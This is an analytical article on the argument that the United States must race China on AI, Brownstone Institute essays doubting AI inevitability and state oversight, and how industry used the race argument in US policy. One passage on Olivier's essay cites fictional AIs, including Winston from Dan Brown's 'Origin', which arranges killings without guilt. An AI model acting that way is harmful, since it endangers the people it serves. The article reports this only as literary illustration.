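# The Brownstone Institute's critique of AI inevitability and the "China will win" argument in AI policy

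## The two claims and the Brownstone Institute

American officials and technology executives often defend the rapid building and adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) by warning that China will win unless the United States moves fast and with few restraints. President Donald Trump made this argument briefly on 13 September 2026 in Doonbeg, Ireland, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He said the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly agreed with him.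 Trump did not rule out regulation altogether, but he proposed no particular rule and attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces".

Trump was making the race argument. Speakers often combine it with the inevitability claim, a prediction that people will build AI and it will spread whatever any person, firm or country decides, which would make resisting it pointless. The two claims are in tension. If AI will arrive on schedule whatever Congress does, nobody has a reason to hurry or to fear that regulation will delay it.

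Trump's remarks show the tension between the two claims. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), and he accused those who wanted brakes of trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". His objection assumes that brakes would work, which conflicts with the claim that AI's advance is inevitable.

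The two claims are consistent if somebody will inevitably build advanced AI but who gets it first is still open. Most defenders probably mean this. On this view, however, American decisions can change the pace of American AI, and whether Chinese decisions can do the same for China becomes a question of evidence. It also does not follow that any particular firm, school or hospital has to adopt AI, since a technology can exist without everyone using it.

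### The race argument in five premises

Officials usually make the race argument in a sentence or two and leave most of its steps unstated. The five premises below are a reconstruction, which fills in what those short statements take for granted:

1. People will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides.
2. The United States and China are racing for the same thing.
3. The leader gains great and lasting power, and a Chinese lead would be far worse than an American one.
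4. American restraint slows only America.
5. Fast adoption with few rules is how a country wins.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put the danger of a Chinese lead most strongly. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that he told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that China's getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI, ranking it above both safety and job losses. By September he was saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The technology journalist Elgan (2026) quotes this and similar statements in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, including one from Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, who feared that China would strengthen its weapons, step up cyberattacks on American industry and threaten long-term economic and national security. A country could recover from the serious harms Coons described,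 but Bessent described a permanent loss, and only a permanent loss would justify putting every other worry about AI second.

House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a version of the last two premises in mid-September, when he said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, relayed the remarks from Reuters for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The first claim is now debated in its own right, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, titled a podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). The second came close to being policy on 29 September, when Trump gathered the heads of the large technology companies at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote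 for the news site Axios that the terms were for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

People mean different things when they talk about a race between the two countries. Some mean a race to build the best frontier model (frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Others mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Still others care about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. A country can lead on one of these and trail on another because they draw on different strengths. Frontier work depends heavily on compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Diffusion depends more on price and ease of access, which favours open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and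 run. Official vocabulary has added to the confusion. On the day of the White House meeting, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), although researchers generally reserve that word for AI far beyond human ability.

Even people who worry about China disagree about whether there is a single AI race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. An opinion article, the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), goes further, arguing that China is competing to scale its technology cheaply and efficiently rather than to develop the best AI, and that the United States still risks losing. This is a reason to worry about China, but a poor argument for hurrying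 the next frontier model.

The full conclusion, that the United States must build and adopt AI fast and keep the rules few, needs all five premises. If governments could decide against building the most dangerous systems, the United States could seek an agreement with China instead of trying to outrun it. If the two countries want different things, one can succeed without the other losing. If a Chinese lead would be brief, or would only bring profit, preventing it would not justify large risks. If Chinese developers slow down when American ones do, either because they learn from American work or because Beijing has fears of its own, the United States could slow down and keep most of its lead. Even a country in a real race might win by means other than speed, such as better security at its laboratories or rules that make people more willing to use the technology.

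If, for illustration, each of the five premises were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five held would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. Defenders can fairly reply that governments guard against disasters without waiting for certainty, and that a one-in-three chance that the argument is fully right might be reason enough to act. But Amodei's case for slowing down also rests on a possible rather than certain danger, so he can make the same reply. Both sides then have to estimate how bad each outcome would be and how much American haste raises or lowers its likelihood.

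The argument's premise that AI is coming whatever anyone decides is also in tension with its premise that the leader's power will last. Elgan points out that advances in AI spread no matter where they originate. He writes that Chinese firms take up American capabilities through open-source models, hiring, academic collaboration, theft and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). American companies that rush ahead therefore speed up China's progress too. His list does not show how quickly any of these channels works, and a follower may stay a year behind even as it keeps copying the leader. Still, the harder it is to stop AI from spreading, the less a lead is worth. The strongest form of the race argument requires the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. Anyone who believes in that has to give up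 part of the inevitability claim, because a power that dominant could decide who else gets advanced AI.

Weaker versions of the argument need fewer premises and are harder to refute. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous can support export controls, legal limits on selling China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, without believing that AI is inevitable or that domestic rules should be light. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, yet Qi reads his letter as an attempt to safeguard the American lead. That reading comes from a newspaper with an interest in presenting all American policy as containment, but the two aims are compatible. Bessent, despite his talk of there being no day after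 tomorrow, has said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create, a stronger demand than Johnson made of them.

### The Brownstone Institute

Most objections to the race argument concern China, but some critics, including writers at the Brownstone Institute for Social and Economic Research, distrust the accompanying claim that AI is inevitable. Jeffrey Tucker, an American libertarian writer and publisher, founded the institute in May 2021 after spending the previous year organising against pandemic restrictions at the American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank. There he helped to arrange the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement calling for an end to lockdowns. Two of the declaration's three authors, Martin Kulldorff and Jay Bhattacharya, took senior roles at Brownstone, which has described itself as the declaration's "spiritual child".

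InfluenceWatch, an online guide to advocacy groups, describes Brownstone as libertarian-leaning. The institute's statement of purpose, reproduced by StratML, a collection of organisations' strategic plans, describes a society that values voluntary dealings between people above all else and keeps force to a minimum, "including that which is exercised by public or private authorities". This objection to private force leaves room to criticise a technology that companies build and sell, which a libertarian who objected only to the state would have little reason to do.

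Brownstone's founders concluded from the events of 2020 that the public and its officials would give up basic freedoms in the name of a health crisis, and InfluenceWatch notes that the institute extends its mission to future crises as well. People who took that lesson from the pandemic are likely to be suspicious when officials tell them there is no choice, whether the reason is a virus or a rival power. Tucker, at least, does not seem to be motivated by a dislike of technology. He has promoted Bitcoin for years, wrote a 2015 book about it and other products of the information economy, and titled an earlier essay collection *It's a Jetsons World*.

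Sympathy for Beijing doesn't explain much either. An issue of the institute's newsletter, *doing nothing is not an option*, featured an essay in which Michael Senger attacked British officials for copying China's lockdown policy. Senger feared that Western governments would imitate China, and a person can share that fear while doubting that they will fall behind it, as defenders of the race argument fear.

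Opinions of the institute are sharply divided. In Hot Air's *The most important new think tank in the world?* (2023), a conservative admirer wrote that nothing better had happened to public policy in many years, and praised Brownstone's writers as remarkable and prolific. David Gorski, a surgeon who writes for the website Science-Based Medicine, criticised the institute in 2022, and the site has described it as spreading anti-vaccine misinformation and promoting disproven treatments. *Brownstone Institute*, a profile by the climate-denial tracking site DeSmog, highlights Tucker's column in the Epoch Times, a newspaper it calls far-right. The criticism of Brownstone's medical claims is a good reason to check the factual claims in its essays on other subjects, but it does not settle whether AI is inevitable or whether American restraint would help China. On those questions, Brownstone's writers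 partly agree with people who reject everything they wrote about Covid.

The institute publishes much of its work as signed essays. The audio edition, *Brownstone Journal*, offers daily readings on public health, philosophy, science and economics. It still covers Covid, and one instalment, by Yaffa Shir-Raz, concerns reports of heart problems among Israeli teenagers in 2021. A signed essay does not necessarily represent the views of anyone else at the institute, so Brownstone's position on AI has to be inferred from the arguments of individual writers.

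## What Brownstone's writers say about AI

Three of the institute's writers discuss very different aspects of AI. Roger Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* is about the governments that might regulate it. Joaquim Couto's *The Real War of the Century* is about institutions that use it to avoid blame, and Bert Olivier's *AI and the Sublime* is about people who forget that a chatbot isn't human. None of the three mentions China, so none answers the "China will win" argument. Only Bate refers to technological inevitability, in half a sentence near the end. But his reasons for distrusting officials who invoke an emergency also apply to the China argument, even if he didn't have it in mind.

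### Bate's case against emergency powers

Bate, an economist whose essay was circulating by January 2026, begins with past scares about technology. People once feared that railways would cause mental breakdowns and that bicycles would make women infertile, and the fears faded as living standards rose. Before Covid he expected fears about AI to fade in the same way. The pandemic changed his mind about institutions rather than about technology. In his account, governments with incomplete data repeatedly chose the most drastic measures, justified them with worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and seldom admitted mistakes.

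He then sorts the people who worry about AI into two camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous by default, because competition ensures that somebody will cut corners. Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark also take the danger seriously but think that careful governance and gradual deployment could keep AI under human control. Both camps want some form of restraint, but Bate complains that people rarely ask whether the institutions that would impose it are fit for the job.

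He explains why they might not be by pointing to incentives. When officials believe that survival is at stake, they gain by looking decisive and damage their reputations by admitting error, so precaution becomes doctrine. The usual justification is that a terrorist or rogue state might build the technology in question. Bate writes that officials then conclude they must act in advance, on a large scale and often in secret. He fears that in AI this would lead to permanent emergency government, with central control of computing, research and the flow of information. He calls the reasoning circular, though "one-sided" would be more accurate, because it counts the danger of doing nothing and leaves out the danger of the remedy. A comparison that included both could still favour acting.

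Bate trusts private firms more than governments because firms face liability, competition, reputational damage and market discipline. He says these do not prevent all harm, but they give a firm feedback when it goes wrong. A government trying to prevent a catastrophe gets much weaker feedback, since it can redescribe its failures as necessities, make others bear the consequences and keep the evidence secret. Bate calls the resulting problem the oversight paradox. Anyone who wants to slow or halt advanced AI has to turn to governments and international bodies because they are the most likely to have the power, but their recent behaviour gives him the least confidence that they would use it sparingly and give it back.

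Bate does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. He says he isn't arguing for complacency, and he asks people to examine calls for sweeping oversight at least as hard as claims of technological inevitability. The blog Straight Line Logic took a harder line in its introduction to a repost of the essay's opening. It mocked the idea that government could regulate AI as it had "regulated" Covid, and called AI perfect for a state that collects and sorts data about its people. Bate barely discusses this use of AI by the state. He treats the state as AI's regulator, but an agency can also buy AI to watch people, which gives it more power without any oversight law.

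### How far the Covid comparison goes

Bate names no pandemic policy and gives no figures, so the comparison will persuade mainly readers who already share his view of what happened. Someone who thinks governments acted too late in early 2020 will draw nearly the opposite lesson. Bate also overstates how long emergency powers last when he writes that authorities rarely surrender them willingly. Governments lifted their stay-at-home orders, and the US federal public health emergency expired in May 2023. Bate could reply that lawsuits, elections and public exhaustion forced governments to give up these powers. If so, outside pressure worked, and it might work on an AI regulator too.

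Lockdowns also burdened far more people than most AI rules would. They restricted almost everyone's daily life, whereas a rule on frontier models would mainly restrict a handful of companies that want to build something new. The strongest reply Bate could make is that such a rule would not stay narrow. As computing gets cheaper, more people can train powerful systems, and a government determined to control all of them would have to watch more and more of the population. That is a good reason to give any such rule an expiry date, so that legislators have to defend each extension.

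Bate mentions in passing that pandemic fear justified emergency authorisations and sweeping research programmes as well as social controls. The comparison with AI policy fits most closely here, because the authorisations and programmes were meant to speed technology up. Officials shortened the usual checks because waiting seemed more dangerous than hurrying. In AI policy, people who fear losing to China make that argument most often.

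### The race argument as a "what if"

Bate does not apply his reasoning to China, but it can easily be applied there. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was China winning global dominance. In Bate's terms, this is a hypothetical about a rogue state. If the hypothetical is frightening enough, people stop considering the harms of hurrying (accidents, lost jobs, a rival provoked into hurrying as well). Bessent's warning that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins works the same way.

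Defenders of the race argument have two good replies. First, China really does have capable AI laboratories and an authoritarian government, though it remains hypothetical that a Chinese lead would bring lasting dominance. Second, some emergencies are real, so showing that an argument relies on fear does not refute it. Bate's reasoning shows at most that those who want to set ordinary checks aside bear the burden of proof.

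Bate has a similar burden of proof. He ends by suggesting that the greatest risk may be that fear of AI justifies controls people later cannot escape. This is also a "what if", and his only supporting example is the pandemic.

He also objects less to the race argument's policies than to its reasoning. A reader who shares his confidence in private firms could reject Bessent's talk of emergency and still agree with Johnson that AI companies can regulate themselves. The same reader would find it harder to accept export controls, which let the government decide who may buy computing hardware and which officials justify by pointing to a hostile state.

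### Whether liability and competition discipline AI firms

Bate gives no examples of AI firms changing course because of lawsuits or competition, so his confidence in these pressures must rest on how they work in general. Liability works when a victim can trace the harm to a firm, prove it in court and collect the money. A business whose AI system deletes its records might be able to do all three, but a pensioner cheated by a stranger using a downloaded open-weight model probably couldn't trace the harm to a firm.

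Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. The owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million, or 1 per cent of the expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can reduce it, but that requires a law, and few insurers would cover a loss of that size.

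Competition punishes a firm whose product disappoints its customers, but it gives the firm no reason to protect anyone else. It can also punish a firm that delays a release for more testing while its rivals go ahead. Bate presents this argument as the core of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, yet later in the essay he lists competition among the safeguards without explaining why the argument is wrong. His position is stronger on ordinary defects, because customers notice them and can switch to another firm.

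Liability also depends on the state, because legislatures and judges decide what an AI company is liable for and courts enforce those decisions. Courts act case by case and usually after the harm, so they are less threatening than an emergency regulator but of little help against irreversible harm.

### Couto on decisions without decision-makers

Couto is more worried about who answers for AI's mistakes. He is a surgeon who trained in Lisbon and the United States, according to his Brownstone Institute biography. In his December 2025 essay, he argues that the real danger is the slow loss of human responsibility rather than a runaway machine. He writes that institutions increasingly treat AI outputs as decisions, even though AI systems calculate probabilities and neither deliberate nor answer for the results.

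Couto separates prediction from judgment. If a bank's software estimates that an applicant has a 12 per cent chance of defaulting, someone still has to decide whether to lend at that risk, and how to treat an applicant whose one bad year followed an illness. Couto thinks institutions would rather not appear to make these judgments, because human judgment is slow and inconsistent and exposes the person who used it to blame. When software refuses a loan or moves a patient down the queue, staff can say that the system did it, which he calls a "bureaucratic alibi". He adds that such systems are hard to challenge once they are embedded, because few people will argue with "The science".

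Couto overstates some of this. He calls AI systems "deterministic by construction", but developers commonly set language models to pick words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. His moral point does not depend on that detail. Responsibility also does not vanish when a bank automates its lending, because people chose the software and set the cut-off. American law already entitles a rejected loan applicant to a statement of reasons, whatever method the lender used. Couto gives no evidence of how often institutions escape blame by pointing to an algorithm, and he does not say what a hospital should do if its software makes fewer mistakes than its tired doctors.

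Couto describes institutions adopting AI partly because it obscures who did wrong. If he is right, this weakens Bate's case for relying on lawsuits to keep firms careful, because liability depends on identifying who was at fault. The problem grows as more institutions adopt AI for this reason.

Couto's account suggests that the spread of AI depends on choices, though he does not discuss whether it is inevitable. Institutions adopt AI because it saves effort and deflects blame, and a legislature or a hospital board could change those incentives, for instance by requiring a named person to sign each decision. That would slow adoption in some places. A defender of the race argument would see the delay as a drawback, but Couto would presumably think it worth accepting.

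Olivier, a philosopher, nearly contradicts Couto, who describes a machine bound by its mathematics. Olivier says nobody can predict AI's behaviour towards people with certainty "or even probability", because it is not human. He borrows Immanuel Kant's idea of the sublime, which covers things too vast for the imagination to grasp as a whole and forces so powerful that people can contemplate them only from safety. His examples come from fiction. Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her*, loves hundreds of people at once and then leaves for a place no human can picture. Winston, the AI in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, arranges killings and feels no guilt.

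Olivier advises the millions who confide in ChatGPT or Claude to remember that they are not dealing with a person. That is sensible, but his fictional examples, Samantha and Winston, do little to support his larger claim. Developers train real systems on human writing and can measure how often those systems misbehave, so people can estimate at least some probabilities. Olivier proposes no policy, and his disagreement with Couto is a good reason not to attribute a single doctrine about AI to Brownstone.

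### Rejecting both inevitability and state oversight

If AI is not inevitable, someone must be able to hold it back, and Bate distrusts the people most likely to do it. One can consistently reject both inevitability and oversight if the danger is modest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools, and argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policy measures. Neil Chilson, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction outright, according to This Is Common Sense's *Everyone Dies?*. If either view is right, the oversight paradox is much weaker, because nobody needs emergency powers over AI.

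The Internet Governance Project's *The Coming AI Bust* (October 2025) also rejects both sides of the AI policy debate, but more pessimistically. It describes one side as people who expect AI to destroy humanity unless the state regulates it, and the other as "aggressive mercantilists" who believe that the winner of a national race will dominate the world. It argues that both are wrong, that both push towards more concentration and centralisation, and that the only cure is for inflated expectations to collapse when they meet business realities. The bust had not come by December 2026. Even if it does come, a crash in AI companies' value would not stop governments and surviving firms from building powerful systems.

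The combination is much harder to defend if AI could be catastrophic. Parents, schools and firms can keep AI out of much of ordinary life by individually refusing it, but that would not stop one well-funded laboratory from training a dangerous model. Anyone who takes that danger seriously has to rely on some institution to prevent it.

Bate's objections apply most strongly to powers that are sweeping, secret and hard to reverse. A narrow law passed in calm conditions, with an expiry date and court review, would avoid many of these objections. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, seems to want something like this. In *The AI Future*, Frazier (2026) calls for "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance" instead of doom and hype. Bate's account of institutions is arguably a reason to legislate early, since a government that waits for a disaster will write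 its rules in the state of mind he describes.

### The quarrel on the right

Other critics of AI on the American right are more willing to use government, often because they fear AI companies more than regulators. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote an essay for The Free Press (2026) titled "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It". According to its summary, the fights over jobs, data centres and safety are basically about who sets the rules, and Big Tech has its own preferred answer. Bate would leave that role mostly to courts and markets.

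*AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, published in the magazine Compact, directly challenges that answer, asking in its subtitle what to do when "the Invisible Hand is building a totalitarian one-world government". It discusses a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank long associated with free markets. The Trump White House had set up no such body when the institute gathered the council's members, most of them socially conservative thinkers. In its founding document, the council states at the start that it will avoid practical issues, so the document offers little guidance on whether to regulate AI.

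Brad Littlejohn, another conservative critic, also brings Covid-19 into his case against AI. In *When the Music Stops*, he accepts that AI may help to cure rare childhood cancers but doubts that this would make up for a surge in teenage suicides and a fall in life expectancy, which are his suppositions rather than findings. He also fears that a skilled elite will use AI while AI uses everyone else. Still, he weighs a technology's benefits against its harms, which Bate accuses governments of failing to do with their pandemic measures.

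Libertarians who welcome AI can share Bate's distrust of the state. A writer for the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, argues that AI could become one of history's greatest tools of liberation if it stays dispersed among competing users, firms and communities, but the most efficient instrument of tyranny ever devised if it is fused with the state. Open-weight models make dispersal partly realistic. The cost of training frontier models and a race that encourages the largest developers to work closely with the government make it harder.

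The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is also wary of hasty regulation, even though it accepts something close to the inevitability claim. Its *Technology and the Human Person* (2026) forecasts that AI will "suffuse every industry and organization" and change the world more than computers, the internet and mobile technology combined. It also warns policymakers against the temptation to propose "something—anything" in response.

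These camps also disagree about China. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the free-market R Street Institute, warns that a "techno-authoritarian future" is far more likely without substantial changes. It credits China's growing success to its embrace of a digital and automated world. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* also contrasts the two countries, saying that the Chinese public is considerably more favourable to AI than the American public, but it treats American mistrust as a sign that a love of liberty survives. Polls showing this difference cannot settle which reading is right, since people whose country has grown rich quickly may simply expect more from new technology.

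*Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins* (2025), published in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, addresses the China argument by posing a dilemma in its summary: Americans can win by embracing technologies that make them more like their enemy, or protect themselves from dehumanising technology and end up subject to a totalitarian power. This gives full weight to a cost that the race argument usually leaves out. It also concedes much of that argument, because the choice is that stark only if refusing the technology really does lead to Chinese rule.

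Conservatives who want to build faster tend to add China to arguments that don't depend on it. Richards (2026), in *America Won't Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas*, warns that the country might lose for lack of compute as local opposition to data centres spreads. The Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* first makes the market argument that where water or electricity is scarce, prices should reflect the scarcity and firms should bear the cost. It then calls the strategic case "even stronger", on the grounds that China is not slowing down. The two arguments can conflict, because if companies had to pay the full price of the water and electricity their data centres use, they might build fewer of them. Someone who relied on prices alone would accept that result, but someone who thinks the country is in a race might ask the government to override it.

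## How the China argument is used in American policy

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology and defence companies soon took the race argument to Washington, and a Transformer investigation has traced how they used it. The investigation draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), an unpublished paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and the investigation's author. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites *When the Chips Are Down* as evidence that Americans have come to believe a race is already under way.

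In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money. He said that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company had to keep up with it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start such a project.

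Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used the argument against regulation in 2018. In Senate testimony after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

In the same year, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an AI race and talk of one could be dangerous. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, drew on their warning and argued that both make safety precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely. Talk alone can have this effect, because a government that believes its rival is hurrying has a reason to hurry too.

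### From the 2021 commission to the export controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, gave the argument official standing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission reported that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition and called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

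Companies that stood to gain asked for some of the same things. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in these years, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The Pentagon might have spent more on AI anyway as the technology improved, so it is unclear from these figures how much effect the warnings had.

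The Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 put another of the commission's ideas into practice. Transformer, citing WIRED, names three officials behind the controls, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that around 2021 and 2022, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a specific worry that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified" advantages. By this reasoning, the United States should help its own companies reach AGI while slowing China down.

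Biden's officials also talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. They privately told Axios reporters that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, according to a January 2025 account quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

### From Andreessen's essay to the AI Action Plan

In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen used the same fear to argue for leaving American companies alone. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and later paid for campaigns against regulating them.

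Some executives made a different argument about China in the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, quotes Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, who cautioned senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place. This is hard to reconcile with the usual warning that rules would handicap America, because if China regulates AI too, American companies would not be carrying the burden alone.

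The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War," with a link to a letter containing a five-point plan. On inauguration day, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a highly capable model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right because Biden had held back American companies without considering whether China would restrict its own. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision made before its release.

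The White House then invited comments on a national AI plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI would probably have wanted looser copyright rules even without competition from China, because they would save it money, though the strategic case for them could still be sound.

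By May 2025, both parties were describing AI as a contest with China. At a Senate hearing that month, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these statements, argues that framing AI as an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation at home.

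Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up infrastructure projects and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

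### Safety rules and state laws

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have made companies test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even if they weren't used for risky purposes, so the warning about China may not have been decisive.

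The link between argument and result is clearer with an executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. He called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He explained, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post, had phoned him that morning, and Zuckerberg and Musk had also spoken to him in the preceding hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

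The order would have imposed very little on developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) examined a leaked draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call* and found that most of it dealt with the government's own computer security. Developers could choose to give officials early access to a new model to find security flaws before release. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. Sacks reportedly argued that the voluntary system could harden into a licensing regime anyway, slow American development and give China the lead.

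Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a review of up to 90 days is a real drawback in a fast-moving field and that voluntary programmes can become compulsory. They still think the security benefit outweighs these drawbacks, and add that companies may hesitate to use new models that nobody has checked. An unnamed source explained the delay more simply, saying that Trump "just hates regulation". The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, so the objectors won a delay of less than two weeks and whatever changes they obtained to the text.

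Companies have also used the argument to push for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's competitive edge. Its chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation and let China surge ahead. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

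Complying with many different state laws costs money, which is a reasonable complaint whether or not China is mentioned. But one strict federal law would replace those laws as well as one weak law would. The complaint therefore supports uniform rules, and people who make it need a further argument for light ones.

The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a freeze on these laws from a budget bill, despite its supporters' warnings about China. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from 2026, combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock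 (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

### Data centres

Nathan Leamer argued for data centres in the Washington Examiner article *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026). He runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. He wrote that a moratorium on construction "does not pause AI. It pauses American AI." He pointed out that China had added generating capacity in 2025 equal to 40 per cent of the American grid, and that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for AI data centres that used domestic chips. He wanted faster federal permits and a national law to override conflicting state rules.

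His figures show that China is building quickly, but he claims that China will "gladly absorb" every megawatt America does not build. He does not explain how a refusal in Virginia would let Inner Mongolia build more than it already plans to. A developer turned away from one American county can also try another. If it succeeds there, the country loses time and perhaps some money but keeps the data centre.

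The argument has worked better in Washington than in the places where companies want to build data centres. The Trump administration opened federal land to data centres and set a 180-day target for issuing permits to qualifying projects. Local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects over two years, according to a Data Center Watch count that Leamer himself cited. New York has since paused new data centres for a year. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national freeze on facilities above 20 megawatts.

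The supposed benefit of beating China in AI is national, while residents near a data centre live with its effects on their water, power supply and land. They can accept that the United States must win the race and still want the data centre built somewhere else.

### Selling chips to China, and refusing to

Politicians and executives use the race argument both for and against selling American AI chips to China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says selling them helps America win because Chinese developers who buy American chips come to depend on American technology, while a ban pushes Chinese rivals such as Huawei to improve. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chip-making equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead, which was "not irreversible". ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)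 sets out both positions and notes Nvidia's financial interest in a Chinese market that Huang has valued at $50 billion.

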